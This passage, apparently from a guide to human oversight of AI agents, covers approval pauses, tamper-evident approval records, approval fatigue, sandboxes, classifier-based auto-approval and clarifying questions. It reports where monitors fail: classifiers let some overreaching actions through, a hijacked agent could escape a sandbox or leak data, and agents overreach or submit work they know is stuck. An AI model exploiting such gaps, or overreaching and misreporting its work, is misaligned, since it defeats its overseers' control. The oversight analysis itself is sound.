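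The manager did nothing wrong. The fault would also appear after a rejection, because the node sends the emails before the manager answers. The developer can prevent it by sending the emails in a separate node, which finishes before the pause and doesn't restart. The developer can also make the action safe to repeat, for instance by having the email tool skip anyone who has already received the message. This is useful even with a separate node, because a node that fails after sending the emails but before finishing can send them again when the harness retries it.

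The rule that decides whether to pause also runs again on resumption. LangChain lets a developer attach a condition to a tool, such as asking only when a call deletes more than ten accounts. The condition must give the same result both times. If it calls for a pause at first but not on resumption, the harness runs the tool and ignores the person's answer, even if the answer was a rejection. A condition can safely depend on the number of accounts in the call, which doesn't change, but not on the number of inactive customers in the database, which may drop while the manager is deciding.

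Other systems handle repetition differently. In one Cloudflare mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools. After an approval, the harness reruns the program from the start but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating those calls. AG-UI requires that an identical answer be safe to send twice, for example when a manager clicks "approve" again because the page was slow.

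### Tying the approval to the action

All these measures depend on the deletion code checking the manager's decision. Often the approval is only a click in one program or a line in a log, while another program has the database password. Several of the failures that Deng and colleagues found, including the workflows that went ahead after "Reject", involved this kind of gap between approval and execution.

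Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose to close the gap by giving the password for the irreversible action to a small separate program, which they call an adapter. The agent never holds it. Each decision goes into a record that nobody can alter afterwards, along with the evidence the reviewer saw. Before acting, the adapter checks four conditions:

- The run passed through the required approval step on the path it actually took.
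- The decision falls under the version of the company's rules, and the state of the record, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
- The thing the adapter is about to act on is identical to the thing the reviewer approved.
- If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it meets the conditions for using one.

For the third check, the system computes a hash, a short code derived from the list's content, when the manager approves the list. If anyone adds or removes an account afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the adapter refuses the action. If the manager edits the list, the record holds hashes of the original, the change and the result. When any check fails, the action doesn't run, and the harness may ask the manager again.

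The hash only detects changes to the list itself. If one of the customers paid an invoice that morning, the list still matches, so the harness also needs the separate check for new logins and payments. The design also depends on the adapter being the only way to delete an account, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that to whoever deploys the system.

The team hasn't tried the design on a working approval system. Instead, they reconstructed the design's records from 271,035 public examples of people reviewing code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The stored hashes matched in every case where the data included the reviewed item. The part that checks for missing approval steps classified all 999 artificial workflows correctly, but the team had written both the workflows and the faults in them. These tests show that the records can be kept, but they don't show that the adapter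 would stop a bad action in a real company.

The same data give some idea of when a company can safely reuse an earlier approval. Reusing a decision only when a new case exactly matched an old one on a fixed set of details would have saved 0.9 per cent of the code reviews, 17 per cent of the translation reviews and 72 per cent of the reviews of writing suggestions. But in about 38 per cent of the saved reviews of writing suggestions, the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision, so people can evidently decide differently on cases that match on those details.

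An automatic rule that skipped the review of short translations if they had passed some basic checks did worse. In roughly 63 per cent of the extra cases it skipped, the outcome differed from the human decision on record, and Bindschaedler and colleagues call the rule unsafe. Many of these differences may have been matters of style rather than errors, but the result is a reason to test any such rule on past decisions before it replaces a reviewer. Reuse would help little with the account deletion anyway, because each list is new and the manager sees only a few a year.

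## Deciding how often to ask for approval

Rating each tool settles the clear cases in the account run, but many actions are harder to classify, such as merging two records that seem to belong to the same customer. For these, the company needs a way to judge whether an approval request is worth the manager's time.

### When a request is worth its cost

A request prevents harm only if the action is wrong and the person notices. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, q the chance that the person catches a wrong action, L the loss they avoid by catching it, and c the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. On average, a request prevents a loss of p × q × L, so asking is worthwhile when

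p × q × L > c

Suppose 1 per cent of merges are wrong, a wrong merge costs $500, and each request for the manager's approval costs $1. If the manager catches 80 per cent of wrong merges, each request prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4. If the manager catches only 10 per cent, each request prevents an average loss of $0.50, which is less than the request costs. The break-even catch rate is 20 per cent.

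The rule compares asking only with letting the action run, so it can recommend a request that gives little protection. If a wrong action cost $100,000, a $1 request to a manager with a 10 per cent catch rate would prevent an average loss of $100 but leave an average loss of $900. Unless the action is worth more than that to the company, forbidding it is better than asking.

The rule can also be used to decide whether a more detailed request is worth the extra time. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people caught 45 per cent of unsafe requests with a short description and about 76 per cent with the most effective screen, which took them 17 seconds longer. With the invented merge figures, the higher catch rate is worth about $1.54 per request, and the extra time costs about 28 cents if the manager earns $60 an hour. However, people also refused more legitimate requests with that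 screen (14 per cent, up from 8), so it is worth using only if each mistaken refusal costs less than about $22.

### How extra requests can reduce protection

So far q has been a fixed number, but it may fall as the number of requests grows. Suppose the agent takes 10 risky actions a day, each with an expected loss of $5, and 40 milder ones, each with an expected loss of $1.50. At a catch rate of 80 per cent, a request about a milder action prevents $1.20 of expected loss and costs $1, so it passes the test. Now suppose that answering 50 requests a day instead of 10 tires the manager, and the catch rate drops to 30 per cent for all requests.

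| | Ask about the 10 risky actions | Ask about all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| Loss prevented per day | $40 | $33 |
| Cost of asking per day | $10 | $50 |
| Net result | $30 gained | $17 lost |

The company now pays five times as much and prevents less harm, although each extra request looked worthwhile on its own. The 40 extra requests would be worthwhile only if the catch rate stayed above about 73 per cent. A company therefore has to judge one person's total load of requests as well as each request separately.

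### Evidence of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with frequent requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default, and just under half believed they read requests carefully. But 76.6 per cent said they checked more closely when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so people may save their attention for requests that look dangerous.

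Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. In a survey of 202 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also looked less closely at what those agents asked to do.

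Some people switch on automatic approval instead of answering requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. The reports cover only incidents, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

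The best evidence that reviewers' behaviour changes over time comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes in public software projects over about seven months. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and reviewers requested changes half as often. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards all code.

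Yu and colleagues think fading attention is the most likely explanation, but approvals would also rise and comments fall if the agents had started writing better code. The comparison with human-written code can't rule this out, because only the agents would have improved. The rise in approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against better code as the explanation, although each reviewer's experience also grows over time. The study didn't measure code quality directly. Reviewing a finished change is also a different task from deciding whether a command may run.

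A high approval rate does not establish fatigue either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If 99 per cent of the proposed actions were fine, a perfectly attentive person would accept 99 per cent. To measure the catch rate, a researcher has to know which actions were wrong.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, scripted the agent's actions in advance and so knew which ones went too far. In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve all 18 actions, and another only the 10 that a model had picked out, which included all seven that went too far. The first group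 blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven and the second 53.9 per cent, so cutting the requests by almost half did not visibly improve blocking.

This result shows that a company can't assume people will judge better just because they get fewer requests. It doesn't refute approval fatigue, because participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is probably too short for them to tire. Some of the seven actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to let the agent do.

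Wang and colleagues support their case for fatigue by comparing approval prompts with browser warnings about insecure connections, which they say users click through more than 90 per cent of the time. For this figure they cite a study of how professional security analysts view alarms, which fits the claim poorly. The comparison is also only an analogy, because a browser warning interrupts the user's own action while an approval prompt concerns an action the agent chose. None of these studies measured how many bad actions the same people caught as approval requests increased, so the size of the drop in q remains unknown.

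### Where to put checks in a long task

When an agent works through many similar steps, the company also has to decide how many it may take before someone checks the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. Its model places the checks to minimize the expected time the person needs to get a correct result.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise existing agents and found a common pattern. People *confirmed* whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the history from the start, *corrected* the first wrong step, and waited while the agent *redid* everything from there.

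The model assigns a time to each of these four stages and a probability of success to each of the agent's steps. It assumes that one error makes everything after it wrong until someone corrects it. If the person last verified step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

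The sum runs over every step m between the two checks. Diagnosis covers steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. T\* is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task across all choices of later checks. The last step always has a check, so a program can start there and work backwards to find the best next check from every earlier step.

Suppose an agent takes 12 steps of 10 seconds each and gets step 2 wrong. With a single check at the end, it redoes 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it redoes only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. If the error comes at step 12, the extra check adds time without reducing the rework.

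Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 39 people preferred them. They saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error occurred early and 2 per cent when it occurred in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it occurred late.

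The average saving would probably be smaller in normal use, because every run in this comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks can only slow those runs down. The user study also didn't test a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway through, so it shows that some checking along the way can save time, but not that the model's placement of checks is better than a rough guess.

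The model doesn't cover fatigue, since it assumes that people recognise every error when they check. In the first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also measures only time, so a wrong deletion counts only for the seconds it takes to redo. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest adding factors other than time and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. In the account run, the model could help decide how often the manager should look at the list while the agent is still building it. It can't schedule checks on the emails or the deletion, because the agent can't redo either.

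### Four ways to ask less often

Every method of reducing requests moves the decision to someone or something else, or to an earlier time.

| Method | Who now makes the decision | What goes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Standing "always allow" grant | The person, before the later actions exist | Later actions that fit the grant but that the person would have refused |
| Sandbox | Whoever set its limits | Everything the agent does inside them |
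| Grouped approval | The person, once for the whole group | A wrong item among many right ones |
| Classifier | A model that follows a written policy | Harmful actions that the model lets through |

A standing grant of permission makes sense if the person has thought about which later actions it should cover, but often they haven't. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people who use AI agents and found that 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Grants also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found a way to narrow permissions again in only two systems, the administrator policies in Cursor and the agent OpenClaw. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes a tool called ConLeash, which reuses an approval only within set boundaries. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts, though this doesn't show that they stopped more bad actions.

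People may also avoid committing to a rule when they have the choice. A third group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run. This group blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went too far (about 40 per cent). Of the 148 that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. Yan assigned part of this group without randomisation, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable than the findings about what went wrong within it.

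A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent can act without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for the commands that Claude Code runs. The commands can change files only in the current working directory and connect only to approved servers, and Claude Code must ask the user about anything outside these limits. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send private files elsewhere without the network limit, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access without the file limit.

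Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. This is the company's own data, and it measures interruptions rather than safety. Fewer prompts don't necessarily make an agent safer, since switching off approval altogether would also remove them. The figure doesn't show how many harmful actions took place inside the sandbox, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

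The sandbox also has gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, the version built into Claude Code restricts commands, but the product's own file tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the computer. Data can leak through any network connection the sandbox allows. For the account run, a sandbox with a copy of the database would let the agent build and test its list without asking anyone. The manager would still need to approve the deletion, because the deletion has to happen in the live database.

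Grouped approvals work best when an error affects the whole group. If the agent used the wrong login table for all 700 emails, the manager may notice it in the first few names. A few isolated errors are much harder to find. If 5 of the 700 addresses are wrong and the manager checks a random 20, the sample has only about a 14 per cent chance of including any of them.

### Classifiers that approve actions

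Claude Code's auto mode goes further than the other methods by having a model approve or block individual actions. Read-only tools and file edits inside the project run without a check. Most other actions, including commands and calls to outside services, go through a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons at more length and makes the final decision.

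The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the task. The system notifies a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

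Anthropic published these error rates for the two stages together. All are company data.

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action let through | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Action let through | 5.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The measured rate differs from the 11 per cent that Willison cited in August 2026, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions or tests. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

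In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A classifier might make the same mistake in the account run and accept a mass deletion as authorised, because the manager asked the agent to close inactive accounts. It also couldn't detect that the list came from the wrong login table, because it doesn't see the query results.

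Cursor, another coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Most actions never reach its classifier, because a list of allowed commands or a sandbox already covers them. The classifier can open files before deciding whether to block an action, since a command such as `python script.py` may be safe or dangerous depending on the script. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and a blocked action goes back to the agent before it goes to a person. About 7 per cent of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. These figures are also the company's own.

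Gomes and McPeak report how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not what share of harmful actions it lets through. A classifier that let every harmful action through could have a lower block rate than one that worked, so a company comparing the two would have to count the harmful actions that ran.

### The dispute over human approval

Wang and colleagues argue that human approval is a more dependable check than a model that guards the agent. A user's instructions are often too vague for a model to judge an action against, and only the user knows some of the missing facts. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that guards it. Wang and colleagues accept that approval prompts wear people out, but they would rather improve the requests than take people out of the decision.

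Anthropic and Cursor argue that asking about everything makes people stop reading the requests, so it adds friction without making the agent much safer. Anthropic doesn't want to rely on classifiers alone either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company argues for fixed technical limits on files, networks and the agent's runtime environment, rather than depending solely on prompts or safeguards in the model. Both companies sell agents and benefit if customers accept fewer interruptions.

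Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice, writing as of April 2026 that "No deployed system trusts an LLM alone to determine whether an action is safe." This is still strictly true of both products, which combine the classifier with allowlists, sandboxes and occasional referral to a person. But when an individual action reaches the classifier, the model's approval is enough for it to run. They also state that no production system screens actions by risk and asks a person only about the dangerous ones. That claim no longer holds, because Auto mode and Auto-review now do much of this, and Auto-review is the default for new users.

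Their argument from practice is much weaker because companies with deployment experience have moved towards screening by models. Their point about missing context has held up better because it matches auto mode's most common failure. The worry about attackers still applies, although hiding tool results from the classifier removes one way to manipulate it.

None of these studies tested people and classifiers on the same actions, and the cases differed too much for the results to show which is better. Auto mode stopped about 83 per cent of the 52 real cases. Volunteers in the approval study stopped 76 per cent of unsafe requests with the best screen, and Yan's participants stopped about 60 per cent when asked to approve every action. Anthropic says auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review each action,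 and that it can't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

In the account run, a classifier could therefore handle the small label corrections, but its approval shouldn't replace the manager's for the deletion.

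## Resolving ambiguity by asking the person

Clarifying questions depend mainly on model-initiated interrupts, because in most agents only the model interprets the instruction and can notice that "inactive" has two meanings. A harness rule can hold every call to the deletion tool, but when the agent queries the database for customers without a recent login, a rule can't determine whether the manager wanted to keep those who still pay.

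A company can still resolve in advance the ambiguities it already knows about. For example, the form that starts the clean-up could require a definition of "inactive". The model has to raise any ambiguities that nobody anticipated.

### What the agent could find out for itself

How much the agent can settle by looking, without asking the manager, depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | In the account example | Can the agent settle it by looking? |
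|---|---|---|
| A fact | Whether the website's login table includes customers who use the phone app | Often, from the database or its documentation |
| A preference | Whether to keep customers who pay but never log in | Sometimes, from earlier decisions |
| A way to resolve conflicting instructions | The manager wants every customer notified by email, but company policy bans emails to people who have unsubscribed | Only if a written rule gives one instruction priority |
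| Authority | Whether the manager may close a reseller's accounts | It can find out who decides, but it can't give itself permission |

Missing authority calls for an approval request to the right person, not a clarifying question.

Preferences are the hardest to sort into those the agent can infer and those it must ask about. If the manager left paying customers out of last year's clean-up, the agent can reasonably assume the same again. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. By default, even the best agent obtained only 44.3 per cent of the details known only to the user by asking for them.

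### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent takes "inactive" to mean "no login and no payment for 12 months", and is 70 per cent sure the manager meant this. Fixing a wrong reading would take 40 minutes, and asking a question takes 5. If the agent acts at once, the expected rework is 0.30 × 40 = 12 minutes, so it should ask. If it were 95 per cent sure, the expected rework would be 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, and it should go ahead.

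In general, let p be the chance that the reading is wrong, R the cost of a wrong reading and c the cost of a question. The agent should ask when

p × R > c

With these figures, the break-even chance of error is 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5 per cent. Unlike the threshold for approval requests, this rule has no catch rate, because the manager supplies an answer rather than looking for an error. The rule assumes that the answer resolves the ambiguity. If one answer in five did not, the break-even point would rise to 5 ÷ (0.8 × 40), or about 16 per cent.

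Both sides of the comparison also have to be in the same unit. Forty minutes of an agent's computing time may be worth less than five minutes of a manager's time, so the comparison should count people's time and any harm from the delay.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to cases with several possible meanings and questions. It defines the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action now. In the example, the question is worth 12 minutes, or 7 after subtracting the 5 minutes for asking it. A question is therefore worth nothing if every answer leads to the same action. The agent can sometimes check this by running the query under both definitions of "inactive". If the two lists are identical, it has no reason to ask.

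Their method works as follows.

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It writes several questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities.
4. It asks the question with the highest value after costs, then repeats the process. When no question is worth its cost, it acts.

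Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative asked questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, which someone has to reset for each task. For example, a threshold of 87.5 per cent is right when a mistake wastes 40 minutes and a question takes 5, but too high when a mistake wastes only 10. The researchers chose the value of a correct result and the penalty for each question, whereas a company would have to estimate both.

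### Where the calculation fails

The calculation is reliable only if the model estimates its own error accurately. Suppose it reports 95 per cent confidence but is right in only 70 per cent of such cases. Going ahead without asking then loses 12 minutes on average instead of the predicted 2, which is 7 minutes more than asking would have taken. A company can check the model's estimates by recording its interpretations with their stated confidence and counting how many were right. If the estimates are accurate, about 5 in 100 interpretations made at 95 per cent confidence will be wrong.

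A model also can't assign a probability to a meaning it hasn't identified. Calculating probabilities for the meanings of "inactive" would not have produced a question about the customers who log in through the phone app.

If nobody can undo the action, 40 minutes of rework won't fix a mistake. Suppose deleting the wrong accounts would cost the company $50,000 and asking a question costs $5. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.01 per cent. The company would need about 30,000 past cases with no mistakes to confirm that the model's error rate was lower than that. No one will have that record for account deletions, so the harness should require approval regardless of the model's confidence.

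Models may not become much more careful when the stakes rise, either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 groups of system maintenance tasks based on real incidents. It varied how clear the goal was, how clearly the instruction identified the target, and how much damage an action could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs of greater potential damage only weakly affected their behaviour.

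### How builders get models to ask

The method that takes the least effort is to instruct the agent to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much answers help a coding agent and whether instructions make it ask for them. It used 500 software issues that human annotators had judged complete, each of which GPT-4o reduced to a vague summary. Six models worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus a simulated user who knew the full issue. In the third condition, the instructions required the models to ask questions.

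Every model solved significantly more issues with answers to its questions than with the summary alone. The largest relative improvement was 74 per cent, such as a rise from 20 to about 35 per cent of issues solved. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had when given the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent of its own full-issue rate.

Some of the gain may have come from the simulated user telling the model which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60 per cent of issues when it obtained that information and 38 per cent when it didn't. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4's success rate with answers as 41.8 per cent in one passage and about 62 per cent in a table, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

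Because the models had to ask questions, the 74 per cent doesn't show whether a model would choose to ask. In a second experiment, each model received either a full issue or a summary, and an instruction that was neutral about asking questions or encouraged it moderately or strongly. In the table, "missed" is the share of summaries on which the model didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of full issues on which it did.

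| Model | Missed, neutral instruction | Needless, neutral instruction | Missed, strong instruction | Needless, strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

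The same strong instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 better on both counts, led Llama to ask about almost everything, and made DeepSeek ask less. A company therefore has to test its wording on the model it uses and retest it after changing models. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so a model that investigated first and asked later would have scored a miss. All six models are now old.

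A second method is to give the model a tool for asking questions, like `ask_user` in Genkit or AskUserQuestion in Claude Code (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*). An agent that can't ask has to guess. In *AmbiBench* (2026), another test of mobile phone agents, an agent that couldn't ask completed 65.2 per cent of tasks with detailed instructions and none of the tasks with ambiguous instructions. But models that have a question tool often don't use it, as the benchmarks below show.

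Builders can also separate the search for missing information from the work itself. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that does this, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system solved 69.4 per cent of issues with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent. The paper reports that the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

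ClarifyGPT, an earlier system, uses another kind of check. It has a model write several programs from the same requirement and asks about the points where they behave differently. In the account run, the agent could write several queries for "inactive customers" and, if they returned different lists, ask the manager for clarification. This doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence, but it would still miss the app users if every query used the website's login table. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, so CONTRA's method checks whether each question is relevant and still unanswered before the agent asks it.

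The fourth method is training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of single responses, which favours answering immediately over asking a question whose benefit comes several turns later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a response for its effect on the rest of the conversation.

1. The model writes a possible response, which may be a question.
2. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns.
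3. The system scores the conversation on whether it achieved the user's goal, how much the user had to read and write, and how engaging it was.
4. Training makes responses that lead to better conversations more likely.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way. After training, it answered 16.5 per cent of maths problems correctly, compared with 11.0 per cent before training and 12.5 per cent when the untrained model was given an instruction encouraging it to ask questions. On coding problems, the corresponding figures were 13.0, 9.3 and 11.0 per cent. The instruction also led the untrained model to ask some unnecessary questions. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. These tests were conversations about text, code and maths, so they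 don't show how the training would affect an agent that can send emails or delete records.

Trinh and colleagues rewarded agents more directly. Their training added 0.3 points for a question about something that was missing and subtracted 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps the agent had found. After this training, a model with 32 billion parameters missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. These results are promising but tentative, because each field had only 30 test tasks.

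### How often models ask at the right moment

HiL-Bench provides the clearest 2026 figures for both kinds of mistake. Each of its 300 database and software tasks contains three to five gaps where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent discovers most of them only as it works. A simulated person answers questions about the gaps and replies "irrelevant question" to any others.

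| Model | Gaps missed, database tasks | Needless questions, database tasks | Gaps missed, software tasks | Needless questions, software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

Here a question counts as "needless" if it didn't concern a gap the annotators had listed. Some of these may have been sensible questions about unlisted gaps, so the true share of needless questions could be lower. The missed gaps are more clearly the model's failures, because several rounds of human reviewers had checked that each gap was realistic and that the agent couldn't work out the answer.

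When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing parts, it solved 39.3 per cent. The drop is partly due to the team's selection of tasks in which a single unresolved gap was enough to cause failure. On a real task, an agent might guess some of the details correctly or produce something useful without them.

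A model that notices a gap may also still not ask about it. In 45 per cent of the Claude failures that the team classed as alignment problems, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

More reasoning may not solve this. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. One resulting instruction, "Output the square of A + B", could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Extra reasoning made the models' code more accurate but barely helped them spot ambiguities. The models also did much worse when a problem contained several ambiguities, as most real instructions to close a company's accounts would.

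The first of Fang and colleagues' two measures gives higher scores to models that ask important questions early. By its formula, a model that asks one of three necessary questions and then stops gets full marks. Only the second measure, which compares the number of rounds with the number needed, shows that the model stopped too soon. Someone choosing a model from a published score should check whether the score counts missed questions.

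An agent that should have asked a question can also get the correct result through a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) checked for this in 78 successful runs of agents that select items on websites. For each run, reviewers recorded whether the agent had received an answer or found enough evidence before it chose. A company can review its own agent's successes in the same way.

Timing matters too, but the evidence is mixed. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at a set point in the run. On short tasks that used many tools, agents succeeded in 78 per cent of cases when told about a missing goal 10 per cent of the way through, 50 per cent when told at 30 per cent, and 39 per cent when told at 70 per cent, which was about the same as if nobody had told them. Missing inputs, such as which data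 source to use, made a smaller difference.

The paper's abstract concludes from this that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, but the paper's other results don't support such a sharp limit. On software repairs, an answer about the goal given 90 per cent of the way through a run still raised success from 46 to 71 per cent. On simulated office work, the timing of the answer made no clear difference. The steep decline was also found in only 18 combinations of task and model. Asking early is still sensible, because later answers led to more wasted work on all three benchmarks.

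Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions without being told to, in 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every task had something missing, so it may equally have asked too little. The right number of questions is hard to determine because the agent could succeed at some of the tasks without the missing information.

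Most of these benchmarks use simulated people who answer immediately and correctly. A real manager may take hours, misunderstand the question or not know the answer, so asking will often help less in practice.

### How to write a useful question

The agent should ask early, but after it has looked at what it can read. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent, because it never came across most of them. In the account run, the best time to ask is after the agent has queried the database and before it sends or changes anything.

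Agents also ask better questions when they look first. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They averaged about four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged six and obtained only slightly more information. Llama asked questions that were too general to be useful, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the user couldn't be expected to know.

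For the account run, a poor question would be:

> Could you clarify what you mean by "inactive"?

The manager would have to work out what the agent is unsure about and write a definition. A better question does most of that work beforehand:

> Which customers should I put on the closure list?
>
> A. No login on the website and no payment for 12 months (860 customers)
>
> B. No login on the website for 12 months, even if they pay (1,200 customers)
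>
> If you don't answer by noon, I'll prepare list A. I won't contact anyone or delete anything based on your answer.

The manager can see from the options what depends on the answer, and can choose one in seconds. According to Anthropic's data, Claude Code already stops most often to offer a choice between approaches. The manager also needs a way to write a different answer, because both options may be wrong. Here, reading "on the website" might remind the manager that many customers only use the app.

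The question combines logins and payments because both affect who is on the list, and two separate interruptions would take longer. Unrelated questions are better asked separately, since the finance clerk may know about payments while the manager decides on the wording of the emails. The agent also shouldn't delay an urgent question to collect more questions.

A default should be the option that does the least harm if it's wrong. Preparing the shorter list is safe because the manager can add customers later. If every option has permanent effects, the agent should wait.

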